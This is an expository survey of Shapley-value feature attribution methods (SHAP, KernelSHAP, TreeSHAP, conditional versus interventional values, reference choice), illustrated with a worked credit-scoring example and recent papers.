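*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) proposes SHAP interaction values, which separate interactions from the effects of individual features, a distinction that a single number per feature hides. Here, they would show A's 0.48 as an effect of the pair, next to separate effects of 1.52 for D and 0.72 for U.

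### SHAP, and how to compute the values

Researchers had applied Shapley values to individual predictions before Lundberg and Lee (2017) published *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, but that paper gave the approach the name SHAP and most of its current popularity. It treats an explanation as a model in its own right,

g(z′) = φ₀ + Σ φ_i z′_i

where z′_i is 1 if feature i is known and 0 if it is not, and φ₀ is the average score. LIME's linear models have the same form. The methods differ in how they choose the φ_i.

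For a linear model with independent features, φ_i is the feature's weight times the difference between the person's value and the average value. For other models, an exact calculation generally needs v(S) for all 2^d sets of features, and each v(S) may be an average over many runs of the model. Three features give the eight rows above, but Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about twenty features. Exact calculation is NP-hard in general (*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*), so analysts either estimate the values or exploit the structure of the model.

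The simplest estimate is the average over a random sample of orders. It is unbiased, and its variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders sampled. D's contribution to A's score is either 1.52 or 2.00, depending on the order, so the standard error is 0.24 with one order and 0.024 with a hundred.

KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, reuses LIME's regression with different weights. A set of known features z′ gets the weight

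π(z′) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |z′|) · |z′| · (d − |z′|) ]

where |z′| is the number of known features and C(d, |z′|) is the number of sets of that size. The weight is infinite when no features or all of them are known, which forces the explanation to match the average score and the person's score exactly. Over all possible sets, the regression coefficients are the Shapley values. In practice KernelSHAP samples the sets.

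These weights have little to do with how close a set is to the person's actual record. In a model with fifteen features, a set with one known feature has 1,716 times the weight of a set with seven, and the same weight as a set with fourteen. LIME would give the set of fourteen far more weight than the set of one, because it is much closer. LIME's usual weights therefore do not yield Shapley values, as Lundberg and Lee point out.

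For collections of decision trees, Lundberg and colleagues found an exact shortcut called TreeSHAP. To find v(S) for one tree, it starts at the top and works down. At a split on a feature in S, it follows the branch that matches the person's value. At any other split, it follows both branches and weights their results by the share of training records that went each way. If a tree for the credit model splits on D, then U, then Y, and only D is known, it follows the missed-payment branch and averages over the branches below, which gives −0.55, as in the table.

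Repeating this for every S takes time proportional to T·L·2^M, for T trees with at most L leaves each and M features. TreeSHAP handles all the sets in one pass. As it descends, it tracks the proportion of sets of each size that reach each branch, because the Shapley weights depend on set size. This reduces the time to T·L·h², where h is the depth of the deepest tree. For a hundred features and a depth of ten, a factor of 2^100 becomes 100. Lundberg and colleagues report 0.08 seconds to explain one prediction of a model with 1,000 such trees.

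### A sensitivity and an allocation

Changing A's answers one at a time lowers the score by 2.5 for D and 2.0 for U, and raises it by 0.5 for Y. These numbers measure the sensitivity of the score to each answer. Shapley values are an allocation, in which fixed shares add up to a fixed total. Two separate steps lead from one to the other:

| Feature | Effect of switching A's answer | A's answer compared with the average, others known | Shapley value |
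|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2.5 | 2.00 | 1.76 |
| U | 2.0 | 1.20 | 0.96 |
| Y | 0.5 | −0.15 | −0.15 |

The first step compares A with the average applicant instead of an otherwise identical person who has not missed a payment. Because 20% of applicants have missed one, A differs from the average by only 0.8 of a full switch of D, and 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.00. This step also changes Y's sign, because switching A to a young file would raise the score, whereas A's older file keeps it slightly below what an average file would give. The second step averages over the orders in which the features become known. The middle column is calculated as if everything else about A were already known, so it counts the interaction between D and U in full for both features and sums to 3.05. The Shapley values count the interaction once and sum to 2.57.

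Sensitivities also don't sum to the effect of switching features together. Switching both D and U lowers A's score by 3.5, but their sensitivities sum to 2.5 + 2.0 = 4.5 because each includes the interaction.

Misreading an allocation as a sensitivity can lead to bad advice. Paying down the card would lower A's score from 0.5 to −1.5, below the cutoff of −0.9, and the lender would approve the loan. Someone who took U's Shapley value to be the effect of paying down the card would expect the score to fall only to −0.46, which is still above the cutoff. The two figures differ because a Shapley value averages many differences, and the effect of changing one input is only one of them. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) warn of this misreading in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*.

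The Shapley values do answer, in their wording, the question "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?", or why the score is 0.5 and not −2.07. This can be a sensible question for a lender who wants to know what makes A riskier than the usual applicant. It is less obviously sensible for A, partly because no applicant in the example has a score of −2.07. Kumar and colleagues raise the same difficulty for averages in general, since there may be no possible input with the average score.

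Gradient methods, which are common for neural networks, include both measures of sensitivity and allocations. Sarpong and Commey group them separately from Shapley methods and from perturbation methods such as LIME. A gradient is the slope of the score at the person's exact record, so it measures sensitivity to tiny changes. If the credit formula is extended to all numbers, its slopes at A's record are again 2.5, 2.0 and 0.5, because the formula is a straight line in each feature taken alone. For curved functions, a slope can be very misleading. In Sarpong and Commey's example, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), the slope at x = 1 is only about 0.034, although raising x from 0 to 1 increases the output by 0.993. Integrated Gradients averages each feature's slope along a straight line from a baseline to the record, then multiplies it by the change in that feature. The results sum to the difference between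 the outputs at the baseline and the record, so this is an allocation. Neither method suits tree models, whose scores move in steps and have a slope of zero almost everywhere.

### Whether the axioms make Shapley values the correct explanation

Shapley values have a defence that LIME lacks. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) says that their axioms supply a principled notion of fairness and consistency and set SHAP apart from heuristic techniques. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) likewise describes the Shapley framework as the only attribution method with four properties. As premises about how to explain a model, they are:

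1. **Efficiency.** The attributions sum to the gap between the person's score and the average score.
2. **Symmetry.** If two features make the same difference to v whatever else is known, they get the same attribution.
3. **Dummy.** A feature that never makes any difference to v gets zero.
4. **Additivity.** If one value function is the sum of two others, each feature's attribution is the sum of its attributions under those two.

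The proof that only one rule satisfies all four axioms can be followed using A's numbers. The gap is the sum of the four dividends 1.52, 0.72, −0.15 and 0.48. Y makes no difference to the last dividend, so by the dummy axiom it gets none of it. D and U are interchangeable in that dividend, so by symmetry their shares are equal, and by efficiency the shares sum to 0.48, so each is 0.24. The other three dividends each belong to one feature. By additivity, each feature's shares can then be added up to give its Shapley value. Any value function can be split into dividends in this way, so the proof is general.

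Lundberg and Lee use different premises. Their "local accuracy" corresponds to efficiency, and "missingness" gives zero to features that are absent. "Consistency" requires that a feature's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the feature makes at least as much difference as before in every context. They add that symmetry follows from consistency, but Van Batenburg (2025) disproves this with a counterexample in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*. A rule that always introduces D first is another counterexample. It meets all three of Lundberg and Lee's conditions but treats interchangeable features differently, giving A's missed payment 1.52 and A's utilisation 1.20. The theorem holds once symmetry is added back as a premise, but symmetry then needs its own defence.

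Consistency itself is reasonable, and it rules out some methods that people have used. Lundberg and colleagues describe a tree that predicts a risk of 80 for patients with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else, and a second tree that gives the same predictions plus 10 for anyone with a cough. An older method by Saabas credits each feature with the change in the expected output at its split. For a patient with both symptoms, this method gives cough 40 in the first tree but only 25 in the second, where cough is the first split, even though cough matters more there. Cough's Shapley value rises from 30 to 35.

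Il Idrissi and colleagues regard efficiency as the one essential property, because it ties the attributions to the quantity the analyst wants to explain. But only an allocation has to satisfy it. The effects of switching A's answers violate efficiency and are still true statements about the model.

Symmetry is harder to defend in general. Il Idrissi and colleagues note that any set of probabilities over the possible orders gives attributions with the right sum, and Shapley values are the special case in which all orders are equally likely. Equal probabilities are a natural default for an analyst with no reason to prefer one order. An analyst may have a reason if some features cause others, and Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposal by Frye and others to use only orders in which causes come before their effects. *Regional Explanations* also finds no strong justification for averaging over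 every subset. Positive and negative differences can cancel, so a feature that influenced the prediction can get a value near zero.

Lundberg and colleagues tested intuitions about equal shares on 34 people recruited online. They showed participants the first fever-and-cough tree, in which a patient's risk of 80 is 60 points above the average, and asked them to divide those 60 points between the two symptoms. An equal split was the most common answer. But the two symptoms are interchangeable in that tree, so the study provides little evidence about interactions between unequal features such as D and U.

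The dummy axiom looks harmless, but it concerns v, not the model. Take W, the recent application for another card, which matches U for 95% of applicants but is not an input to the model. Suppose that A has W = 1 and the analyst includes W among the features to explain. The attributions then depend on how v fills in unknown answers:

| Value function | D | U | Y | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional: draw unknown answers from all applicants | 1.76 | 0.96 | −0.15 | 0 |
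| Conditional: draw them from applicants who share the known answers | 1.83 | 0.49 | −0.15 | 0.39 |

Both rows satisfy all four axioms. Under the conditional version, W gets credit because knowing W helps to predict U, so almost half of U's attribution goes to a feature that the model never receives. The interventional row is clearly better as an account of what the model does. Kumar and colleagues stress its drawback, which is that it combines one person's answers for the known features with other people's answers for the unknown ones. It may therefore run the model on records that no real person has, where the model's outputs mean little. They also observe that Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional version, while KernelSHAP computes an interventional one. A reader therefore cannot tell from the label "SHAP values" which row they are looking at.

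Additivity rules out some unreasonable ways of dividing a prediction. Kumar and colleagues describe a rule that gives zero to features that make no difference and shares the gap equally among the rest. This rule meets the other three axioms, but it would give each of A's features 0.86, as if the older credit file had counted against A as much as the missed payment. Additivity also suits models that are sums of trees, since TreeSHAP can explain each tree and add up the results. But Kumar and colleagues quote game theorists who call additivity "mathematically convenient", and they doubt that it leads to useful explanations of models that are not additive. In their example, the model multiplies independent features that average zero. Every feature gets an equal share of the output, so for values of 10 and 0.1, whose product is 1, each gets 0.5.

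Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) reach nearly the opposite verdict in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*. They keep only linearity, a version of additivity, and reject efficiency and the dummy axiom as too restrictive. They prove that, for a smooth model, the three axioms together force every attribution to equal a gradient multiplied by the distance from a baseline, plus a remainder that is small when the model is nearly linear. In the simplest case of their method, a feature's attribution is the model's average output with that feature held at the person's value. The closest equivalents for A are the single-answer rows of the value table, −0.55, −1.35 and −2.22, which do not sum to anything useful. It is hard to call the list of axioms self-evident when some researchers are most suspicious of the one that others keep.

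By the theorem, once an analyst has fixed the features and the value function, the Shapley values are the only allocation with these properties. This is an advantage over LIME, whose results depend on a kernel width that nobody can derive from first principles. But the axioms only govern how to share v, and do not justify the choice of v itself. Il Idrissi and colleagues consider the choice of value function more important than the choice of sharing rule, and A's numbers support this view. With all orders equally likely, U's attribution is 0.96. Always putting D first raises it to 1.20, while switching to the conditional value function cuts it to 0.49.

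The analyst also decides which output to explain. Suppose it is the lender's decision, coded as 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval. The average is then 0.08 and A's gap is 0.92, which divides into 0.56 for D, 0.36 for U and 0 for Y. Y's share is zero because the age of the file never changes a decision, even though A's older file lowered A's score relative to the average. Comparing A with a single approved applicant instead of the population average would change the numbers again.

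## How local a local explanation is, and whether local explanations add up to a global one

Shapley values for one applicant depend on average scores that include people quite unlike that applicant, so they can change when the model changes only how it scores other people. In the credit model, the interaction term is zero for someone with high utilisation and no recent missed payment, and this person's Shapley value for U is 0.66. If the lender raises the weight on the interaction from 1.0 to 5.0, scores stay the same for everyone without a missed payment, but this person's value for U rises to 0.90 and their value for D falls from −0.44 to −1.00.

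### Credit for features that a prediction does not use

In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel give a starker example. Their model has two regimes:

f = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ if X₆ ≤ 0, and f = a₃X₃ + a₄X₄ if X₆ > 0

For a person with X₆ ≤ 0, changing X₃ or X₄ never changes the score, yet both features generally get a nonzero Shapley value.

This happens because Shapley values average over the orders in which features become known. Suppose the features are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and all four weights are 1. If X₃ becomes known after X₆, the regime is already settled and X₃ makes no difference. If X₃ comes first, X₆ is still random, so half of the simulated records fall in the second regime, and learning that X₃ = x₃ changes the expected score by x₃/2. Each case covers half of the orders, so the Shapley value of X₃ is x₃/4. By the same reasoning, the value of X₁ is 3x₁/4. For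 a person with x₁ = 0.2 and x₃ = 0.9, X₁ gets 0.15 and X₃ gets 0.225, so X₃ ranks above X₁ even though the model uses X₁ and not X₃ for this person.

Amoukou and Brunel prove a general version for models that are linear within rectangular regions of the input space, again assuming independent features. A feature's Shapley value is then a sum with one term for every region, including those the person is not in. Each term contains the feature's coefficient in that region multiplied by the gap between the person's value and the feature's average there. The term also depends on the probability of landing in the region when some of the person's values are fixed and the rest are random, and it has an additional part if the feature helps define the region's boundary. Coefficients from other regions therefore affect the Shapley value whenever fixing some set of the person's values leaves those regions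 possible.

The theorem is compatible with the dummy axiom, since a feature that the model does not use anywhere still gets zero. Amoukou and Brunel extend their conclusion to piecewise linear neural networks, but the theorem does not cover slanted boundaries, which the regions of these networks usually have.

Whether the credit to X₃ is an error depends on what the explanation is meant to show. Shapley values start from an average score that covers both regimes, and X₃ changes the expected score when X₆ is unknown. But a reader would be wrong to conclude that the model used X₃ for this person.

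The kernel width controls how local a LIME explanation is. Amoukou and Brunel used LIME to explain a random forest trained on the German credit dataset, which has 1,000 people and 20 features. When they halved the kernel width, a fifth of the coefficients changed sign.

### Explaining a region instead of a point

Amoukou and Brunel propose a compromise called R-LOCO, which gives one explanation to a whole group of similar cases:

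1. Train one predictor on all the features, and others that each leave out one feature.
2. For every record, measure how much worse the prediction gets without each feature.
3. Group the records that have similar patterns of loss.
4. Average the losses within each group, and use these averages as the explanation for every member.

The method assigns a new person to the group whose records are closest to theirs. It needs only a table of inputs and predictions, so an analyst can use it without access to the model.

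They tested it on three artificial models with known regimes. For each person, they counted how many of that person's active features each method ranked at the top. They left out features, such as X₆, that only select the regime.

| Method | Linear regimes | Curved regimes | Regimes with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO, given the true regimes | 100% | 100% | 94% |
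| Shapley values | 41% | 30% | 44% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| One global ranking for everyone | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The 41% for Shapley values looks too low. For the linear model, which is the one worked through above, ranking the exact Shapley values by size puts active features in about 80% of the top two places. Shapley values also credit inactive features, but here they should clearly beat a global ranking, so the table probably exaggerates R-LOCO's lead.

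On real data nobody knows the true regimes, so Amoukou and Brunel set the highest-ranked features to zero and measured how much this damaged the predictions. R-LOCO's choices did the most damage on a diabetes dataset. On Californian house prices, R-LOCO was best for the top three features, but another regional method was slightly better beyond that. R-LOCO can also miss regimes. If the output is X₂ when X₁ is positive and −X₂ when it is negative, leaving out either feature raises the squared error by the same amount in both regimes, so the two regimes have identical patterns of loss. Adding the signed change in the prediction to each pattern fixes this case.

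In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) look for regions where different attribution methods agree. The methods disagree because they treat interactions and correlated features differently, so the regions should have little interaction or correlation between features. In the credit model, splitting applicants on D is enough, because the model is additive within each group. Compared only with other people who have missed a payment, Applicant A gets 1.20 for U, −0.15 for Y and 0 for D, with no interaction left to divide between features. D gets 0 because everyone in the group has missed a payment. The attributions therefore don't reflect A's missed payment, and A would also need to know how the lender defined the group.

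Another approach makes the region itself the explanation. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) scores a region by multiplying the probability that a random record inside it produces the output in question by the probability that a random record outside it does not. For refusals in the credit model, the region D = 1 scores 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, because the lender approves 60% of the people in it. The region D = U = 1 scores 1. A neural network's exact region is usually too irregular to read, so Chen and colleagues search for a simple region with a high score.

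In *VARSHAP*, Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) keep the Shapley formula but apply it to the variance of the model's output. A feature's attribution measures how much fixing that feature reduces the variance when unknown features vary slightly around the person's own values, instead of across the whole population. In one test, they simulated three groups of patients with the same formula for the outcome, then changed the formula for one group only. For a patient at the centre of an unchanged group, SHAP's value for one feature went from positive to negative, while VARSHAP and LIME were more consistent.

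VARSHAP's average rank across three datasets and a dozen measures was 3.39, against 3.74 for the better version of KernelSHAP. It ranked ahead because its explanations were more concise and, on most tests, more stable, but it did not come first on any measure of faithfulness. VARSHAP has other drawbacks. Its attributions add up to the local variance rather than the gap in scores, and they do not show whether a feature raised or lowered the score. It is also unclear how to vary a yes/no answer slightly.

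### Averaging local attributions into a global ranking

Many analysts also go in the other direction and build a global explanation out of local ones. They compute SHAP values for m records and rank each feature j by

I_j = (1/m) Σ |φ_ij|

where φ_ij is the feature's value for record i. In the credit model, the Shapley values of D and U are:

| Group | Share of applicants | D | U |
|---|---|---|---|
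| D = 0, U = 0 | 48% | −0.34 | −0.44 |
| D = 0, U = 1 | 32% | −0.44 | 0.66 |
| D = 1, U = 0 | 12% | 1.36 | −0.64 |
| D = 1, U = 1 | 8% | 1.76 | 0.96 |
| Average absolute value | | 0.608 | 0.576 |

Y's average is 0.21, so D ranks first, U second and Y third. But U has a larger attribution than D in the first two rows, which cover the 80% of applicants with no missed payment. D ranks first overall because its attributions are so large for the other 20%. If only 10% of applicants had missed a payment, U would rank first under the same model.

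The absolute values are necessary because each feature's signed values average exactly zero here, but they hide the direction of the effect. Half of D's 0.608 comes from missed payments that raise the score, and half from clean records that lower it.

The interaction is also lost in the averages. The additive surrogate from earlier, −3.08 + 1.9D + 1.2U + 0.5Y, has no interaction and refuses more applicants than the credit model, but its three averages are exactly the same, so the two models have identical rankings. A ranking makes no predictions, so its fidelity can't be measured as a surrogate's can.

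*φ-Table* restores some of this information by fitting a linear surrogate to the top-ranked features and listing its coefficients, with confidence intervals, next to their SHAP importance. The most important feature can still have a linear coefficient of zero. This happens to X₁ if the output is a large multiple of X₁² plus a small multiple of X₂, and X₁ is symmetric around zero. In tests on seven real datasets, the surrogate's R² was only 0.40 for bike rentals, where 36% of the top features had confidence intervals that included zero. For a power plant's output, every top feature had a clear direction and the R² was 0.98. For the credit model, such a table would correctly show three positive coefficients, but with an R² of 0.96 there would be little sign of the interaction.

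Shapley effects avoid averaging local values. They apply the Shapley formula to a quantity that is already global, the share of the variance in scores that a set of features explains:

v(S) = Var(E[f | X_S]) / Var(f)

The result is 59% for D, 36% for U and 5% for Y, compared with 44%, 41% and 15% for the averages above when rescaled to sum to 100%. Variance squares every deviation, so the large effects of relatively rare missed payments count for more. Amoukou and Brunel point out that learning another feature's value never reduces the explained variance, so Shapley effects cannot be negative and contributions cannot cancel out. Sarpong and Commey describe a related measure, SAGE, which divides up the model's predictive performance instead, so it needs records of actual outcomes.

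Analysts often use aggregated SHAP values to decide which features to drop. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) show in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* that this can go wrong even if a feature's SHAP value is exactly zero for every real record. In their example, the real records lie on a ring in two dimensions, and the model's output varies along the ring with both features. Interventional SHAP mixes values from different records, so it also runs the model at points off the ring. Bhattacharjee et al. chose the outputs at those points to make the first feature's SHAP value zero everywhere on the ring.

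To fix this, they shuffle each column of the data independently before computing and averaging the SHAP values. The average then covers the artificial combinations too, and they prove that a feature with a small average has little effect on the output. The guarantee also holds for KernelSHAP, no matter how poorly it approximates the true Shapley values.

### Local and global attributions inside a language model

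Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared local and global SHAP values by intervening on a model. The model was GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. They used a sparse autoencoder to re-express its internal activity as 32,768 features, most of them inactive at any time. They then trained two small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a film review was positive, and computed SHAP values for the probes.

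For each of 100 sentences, they took the 20 features with the largest local SHAP values and the 20 with the largest global ones. They switched off each feature in turn and measured how far GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word moved. The table gives the average rank correlation between the SHAP values and these effects, where 1 would be a perfect match:

| Probe and comparison | All features: local | All features: global | Active features: local | Active features: global |
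|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, size of effect | 0.41 | −0.27 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Linear, direction | 0.14 | −0.16 | 0.14 | −0.31 |
| Neural network, size of effect | 0.35 | −0.22 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| Neural network, direction | 0.10 | −0.24 | 0.09 | −0.44 |

With all features included, local values predicted the size of the effect of switching off a feature better than global values did in all 100 sentences. But many globally important features are inactive in a given sentence, and switching them off does nothing, so local values have an advantage just because they reflect which features are active. When Xie and Al-Moubayed kept only the active features, this advantage disappeared for the linear probe and reversed for the neural network.

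Local values still did better on direction, and Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that averaging destroys directional information. The test is weak evidence for this, because their global value is the average of signed SHAP values, not absolute ones. For the linear probe, that average equals the feature's weight times the difference between its mean activity in 2,000 evaluation sentences and in 100 background sentences. Both sets are random samples of the same reviews, so the difference and its sign are mostly due to chance. The local correlations with direction are also low, at 0.14 or less. The results therefore provide little evidence about the usual ranking by absolute values.

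### Why the global problem can be easier to compute

Koriche and Bounia show that explaining a whole model can be easier than explaining one prediction when the explanation is a small set of decisive features. Finding the best set of a given size for a single person is NP-hard, even if the model is a decision tree. For the whole population, their algorithm finds a nearly optimal set with high probability, using only a black-box model's predictions.

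This is surprising, because global relevance is an average of local relevance. One difference is that adding a feature never lowers the average, but it can lower the relevance for an individual. For example, one approved applicant has a missed payment and low utilisation. With no features known, a random applicant gets the same decision with probability 0.92. Adding D cuts this to 0.6, and only adding U as well raises it to 1, although both steps raise the global relevance. A search that adds one feature at a time could easily go wrong because of the initial drop.

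The algorithm assumes independent features, and its running time depends on (ck/ε)^k, where k is the size of the set, c is the largest number of values a feature can take, and ε is the permitted shortfall in relevance. For a set of five yes/no features and a shortfall of 0.1, that factor is 100⁵, or ten billion.

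## How the choice of reference changes an attribution

Most of the attributions for Applicant A so far have divided the gap between A's score of 0.5 and the average score of −2.07. The lender could instead compare A with a person whose loan it approved. A's record and the model would stay the same, but the gap would change, and so might the features that account for it. Readers therefore need to know which reference was used to interpret an attribution correctly.

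### Applicant A against three approved applicants

To compare A with one other record r, the analyst starts from r and swaps in A's answers one at a time. The value function is

v(S) = f(x_S, r_rest)

which is the score of a mixed record with A's answers for the features in S and r's answers for the rest. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call the resulting attributions Baseline Shapley values, and Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, apply them to refused loans. They sum to f(x) − f(r), the gap between the two scores.

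Take a reference with no missed payment, low utilisation and an older file, whose score is −3.0. A's missed payment adds 1.5 if it enters before A's utilisation and 2.5 if it enters after, so D gets 2.0. U adds 1.0 or 2.0 and gets 1.5. The table also compares A with two other approved applicants:

| Reference (D, U, Y) | Reference's score | Gap | D | U | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | −3.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0 |
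| (1, 0, 0) | −1.5 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 1) | −1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The last two references have the same score but lead to different reasons, and both explanations are exactly right about the model. The person in the second row has also missed a payment and differs from A only in utilisation. The person in the third row also has high utilisation, so A's missed payment accounts for more than the whole gap in score, and A's older file offsets part of that effect.

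A feature's attribution is zero whenever the applicant and the reference have the same value for it. A lender that always chose references that matched the applicant on some feature would never report that feature as a reason, however much weight it had in the model.

### Averaging over many references

In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) prove that interventional Shapley values, which draw unknown answers from all applicants, are the average of the baseline values over the whole population. For A, D's attribution is 2.0 against the 48% of applicants with D = U = 0, 2.5 against the 32% with D = 0 and U = 1, and 0 against the 20% who have missed a payment. The average is 0.48 × 2.0 + 0.32 × 2.5 = 1.76, the Shapley value computed earlier.

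That population includes other refused applicants. Leaving them out raises D to 1.91 and U to 1.04. The change is small because the lender approves 92% of people. In one of Merrick and Taly's examples, a model trained on Lending Club data has a cutoff that accepts only 15% of applications, so comparing someone with all applicants mostly means comparing them with other rejected people. When one rejected borrower with a high income was compared with all applicants, the credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each accounted for 0.00 of the gap in predicted default probability. When the same borrower was compared only with accepted applicants, those features accounted for 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts had the largest attribution in both comparisons.

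An average can also hide disagreement among the references. Suppose the lender compares A with the approved applicants whose scores are within one point of the cutoff. D and U tie at an average of 1.11 each, but D gets 0 and U gets 2.0 against the applicants who have missed a payment, while D gets 2.5 and U gets 0 against the rest. A slightly narrower band or a slightly different mix of applicants would break the tie.

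Merrick and Taly found a more extreme case in a model of hourly bike rentals. The time of day had the largest attribution of any feature in over 60% of the individual comparisons, but its average attribution was only 3 rentals, compared with 47 for temperature, because its positive and negative values cancelled. They recommend looking at the spread of attributions before relying on an average. They also group references that give similar attributions and report each group separately.

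How relevant the average is depends on the people in it. Merrick and Taly drew references uniformly from all possible feature values for a model that predicts high incomes. For a person with no capital gains, almost the whole attribution, −0.79, went to capital gains. Nearly all of the artificial references had capital gains, although over 90% of the real people in the data have none.

In practice, analysts average over a sample of references, which adds noise. With 100 references, the attribution to the time of day in the bike model was −10 rentals, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15. *RelShap* (2026) treats the choice of reference data as negligible as long as the alternatives have the same distribution. That is right for two large random samples of the same applicants. But replacing all applicants with approved ones changes the quantity the analyst is estimating. *Explanation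 Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) makes this point about background datasets in general.

### Two identical features

Conditional Shapley values, by contrast, draw unknown answers only from people who share the known ones. In symbols, the two value functions are

interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

They agree when the features are independent, but they differed for W, the recent card application that usually matches U. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use an even simpler case. Two yes/no features are always equal, each is 1 for half of the population, and the model reads only the first, so f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. For someone with both features equal to 1, the expected outputs are:

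| Known features | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

In the interventional column, learning x₂ never changes the value, so x₁ gets the whole gap of 0.5. In the conditional column, whichever feature comes first reveals the output, so each gets 0.25. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) call the interventional version true to the model and the conditional version true to the data, and argue that the choice should depend on the application.

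Janzing and colleagues think the interventional version is the correct one. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into a program. One characteristic may cause another in the world, but inside the program only the inputs cause the output. To find the effect of one input, an analyst should set it and leave the others at their usual values, without adjusting them to fit. On this view, Lundberg and Lee were right to use interventional values in KernelSHAP, even though they meant them as an approximation to conditional ones.

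In an example from Merrick and Taly, a model recommends men, and only men, for jobs at a moving company, and every good lifter in the data is male. For a man who is a good lifter, the conditional version attributes 0.05 each to sex and lifting ability, which would suggest to an auditor that the model uses both. The interventional version attributes 0.10 to sex and nothing to lifting ability.

Chen and colleagues also tested the two versions on a logistic regression trained on LendingClub loans. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then set up to ten of them to the population average in that order. The interventional ranking lowered the predicted log odds of default much faster. But in a linear model, setting a feature to its average lowers the log odds by exactly that feature's interventional value, so the interventional ranking was almost certain to do better on this test.

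One argument for conditional values is that interventional values rely on artificial records, such as (1, 0) here. According to *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for conditional values, these records can lead to misleading conclusions when features depend strongly on one another. Credit files contain many such features. For example, utilisation is the card balance divided by the limit, so replacing the balance alone produces a record in which the three values are inconsistent.

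In the same example, a second model that reads x₂ instead of x₁ has the same output for every real person, but its interventional attributions are swapped between the two features. Conditional attributions are the same for both models because they depend only on outputs for records that occur.

Conditional values can also be more useful when the model is only a tool for studying the world. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso model, which tends to keep one of several correlated features and drop the others. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by interventional values, because conditional values also gave credit to genes the model had dropped. With Elastic Net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated features, interventional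 values also spread some of the credit.

An auditor may also want this sharing, because a lender could exclude a protected characteristic and still rely on something closely correlated with it. A conditional attribution to the excluded characteristic would be a warning of this. Chen and colleagues point out that a plain analysis of correlations could reveal the same thing.

Conditional values also have problems, which is why Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22. One problem is that they depend on which features the analyst lists. Suppose Applicant A's file contains C, an exact copy of U. If the analyst leaves C out, the conditional values are 1.76 for D and 0.96 for U. If the analyst includes it, they are 1.84 for D, 0.44 for U and 0.44 for C. Listing the redundant column cuts U's attribution by more than half and raises D's, although the model and the score are the same.

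The conditional distribution is also usually unknown. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if an analyst estimates it directly from the training records, and each of a person's values is unique, as an exact income might be, all features get equal attributions. Any one value identifies the person, so whichever feature comes first takes the whole gap, and averaging over orders then gives each feature the same share. Smoothing the data helps, but there is no obvious rule for how much to smooth. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard but notes that analysts typically have to approximate the distribution.

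The interventional and baseline versions are still the better choice for a refused applicant, who wants to know how the lender's formula used the record. The lender can reduce the problem of impossible records by replacing balance, limit and utilisation together.

### Which approved applicants to use

An explanation that is true to the model still requires a choice of which people to use as the reference. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) observes that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point, and that moving from zeros to means or medians can fundamentally change the attributions. Sundararajan and Najmi see this flexibility as an advantage. For a refused loan, they suggest a baseline that shares the applicant's unchangeable features, so that all the attribution goes to features the applicant can act on. If A cannot undo the missed payment, the reference becomes (1, 0, 0) and utilisation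 is the only reason given. This is useful advice for A, but it leaves out the missed payment, which raised the score by 2.5.

Merrick and Taly would choose the reference to suit the question. To explain why a program gave an essay a B+, they would compare that essay with those that got an A−, the next grade up, instead of with all essays. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, likewise argue that analysts have to justify their choice of comparisons by the setting. The Shapley axioms cannot justify that choice, because they hold equally for every row of A's table. At a minimum, the analyst should report the baseline with the attribution, as *OperatorSHAP* (2026) recommends for models of physical systems.

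Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured how much the choice of reference matters when all the references are approved applicants with nearly the same score. They note that the official interpretations of Regulation B, the US rule on credit notices, describe comparisons both with all applicants and with people at or slightly above the passing score.

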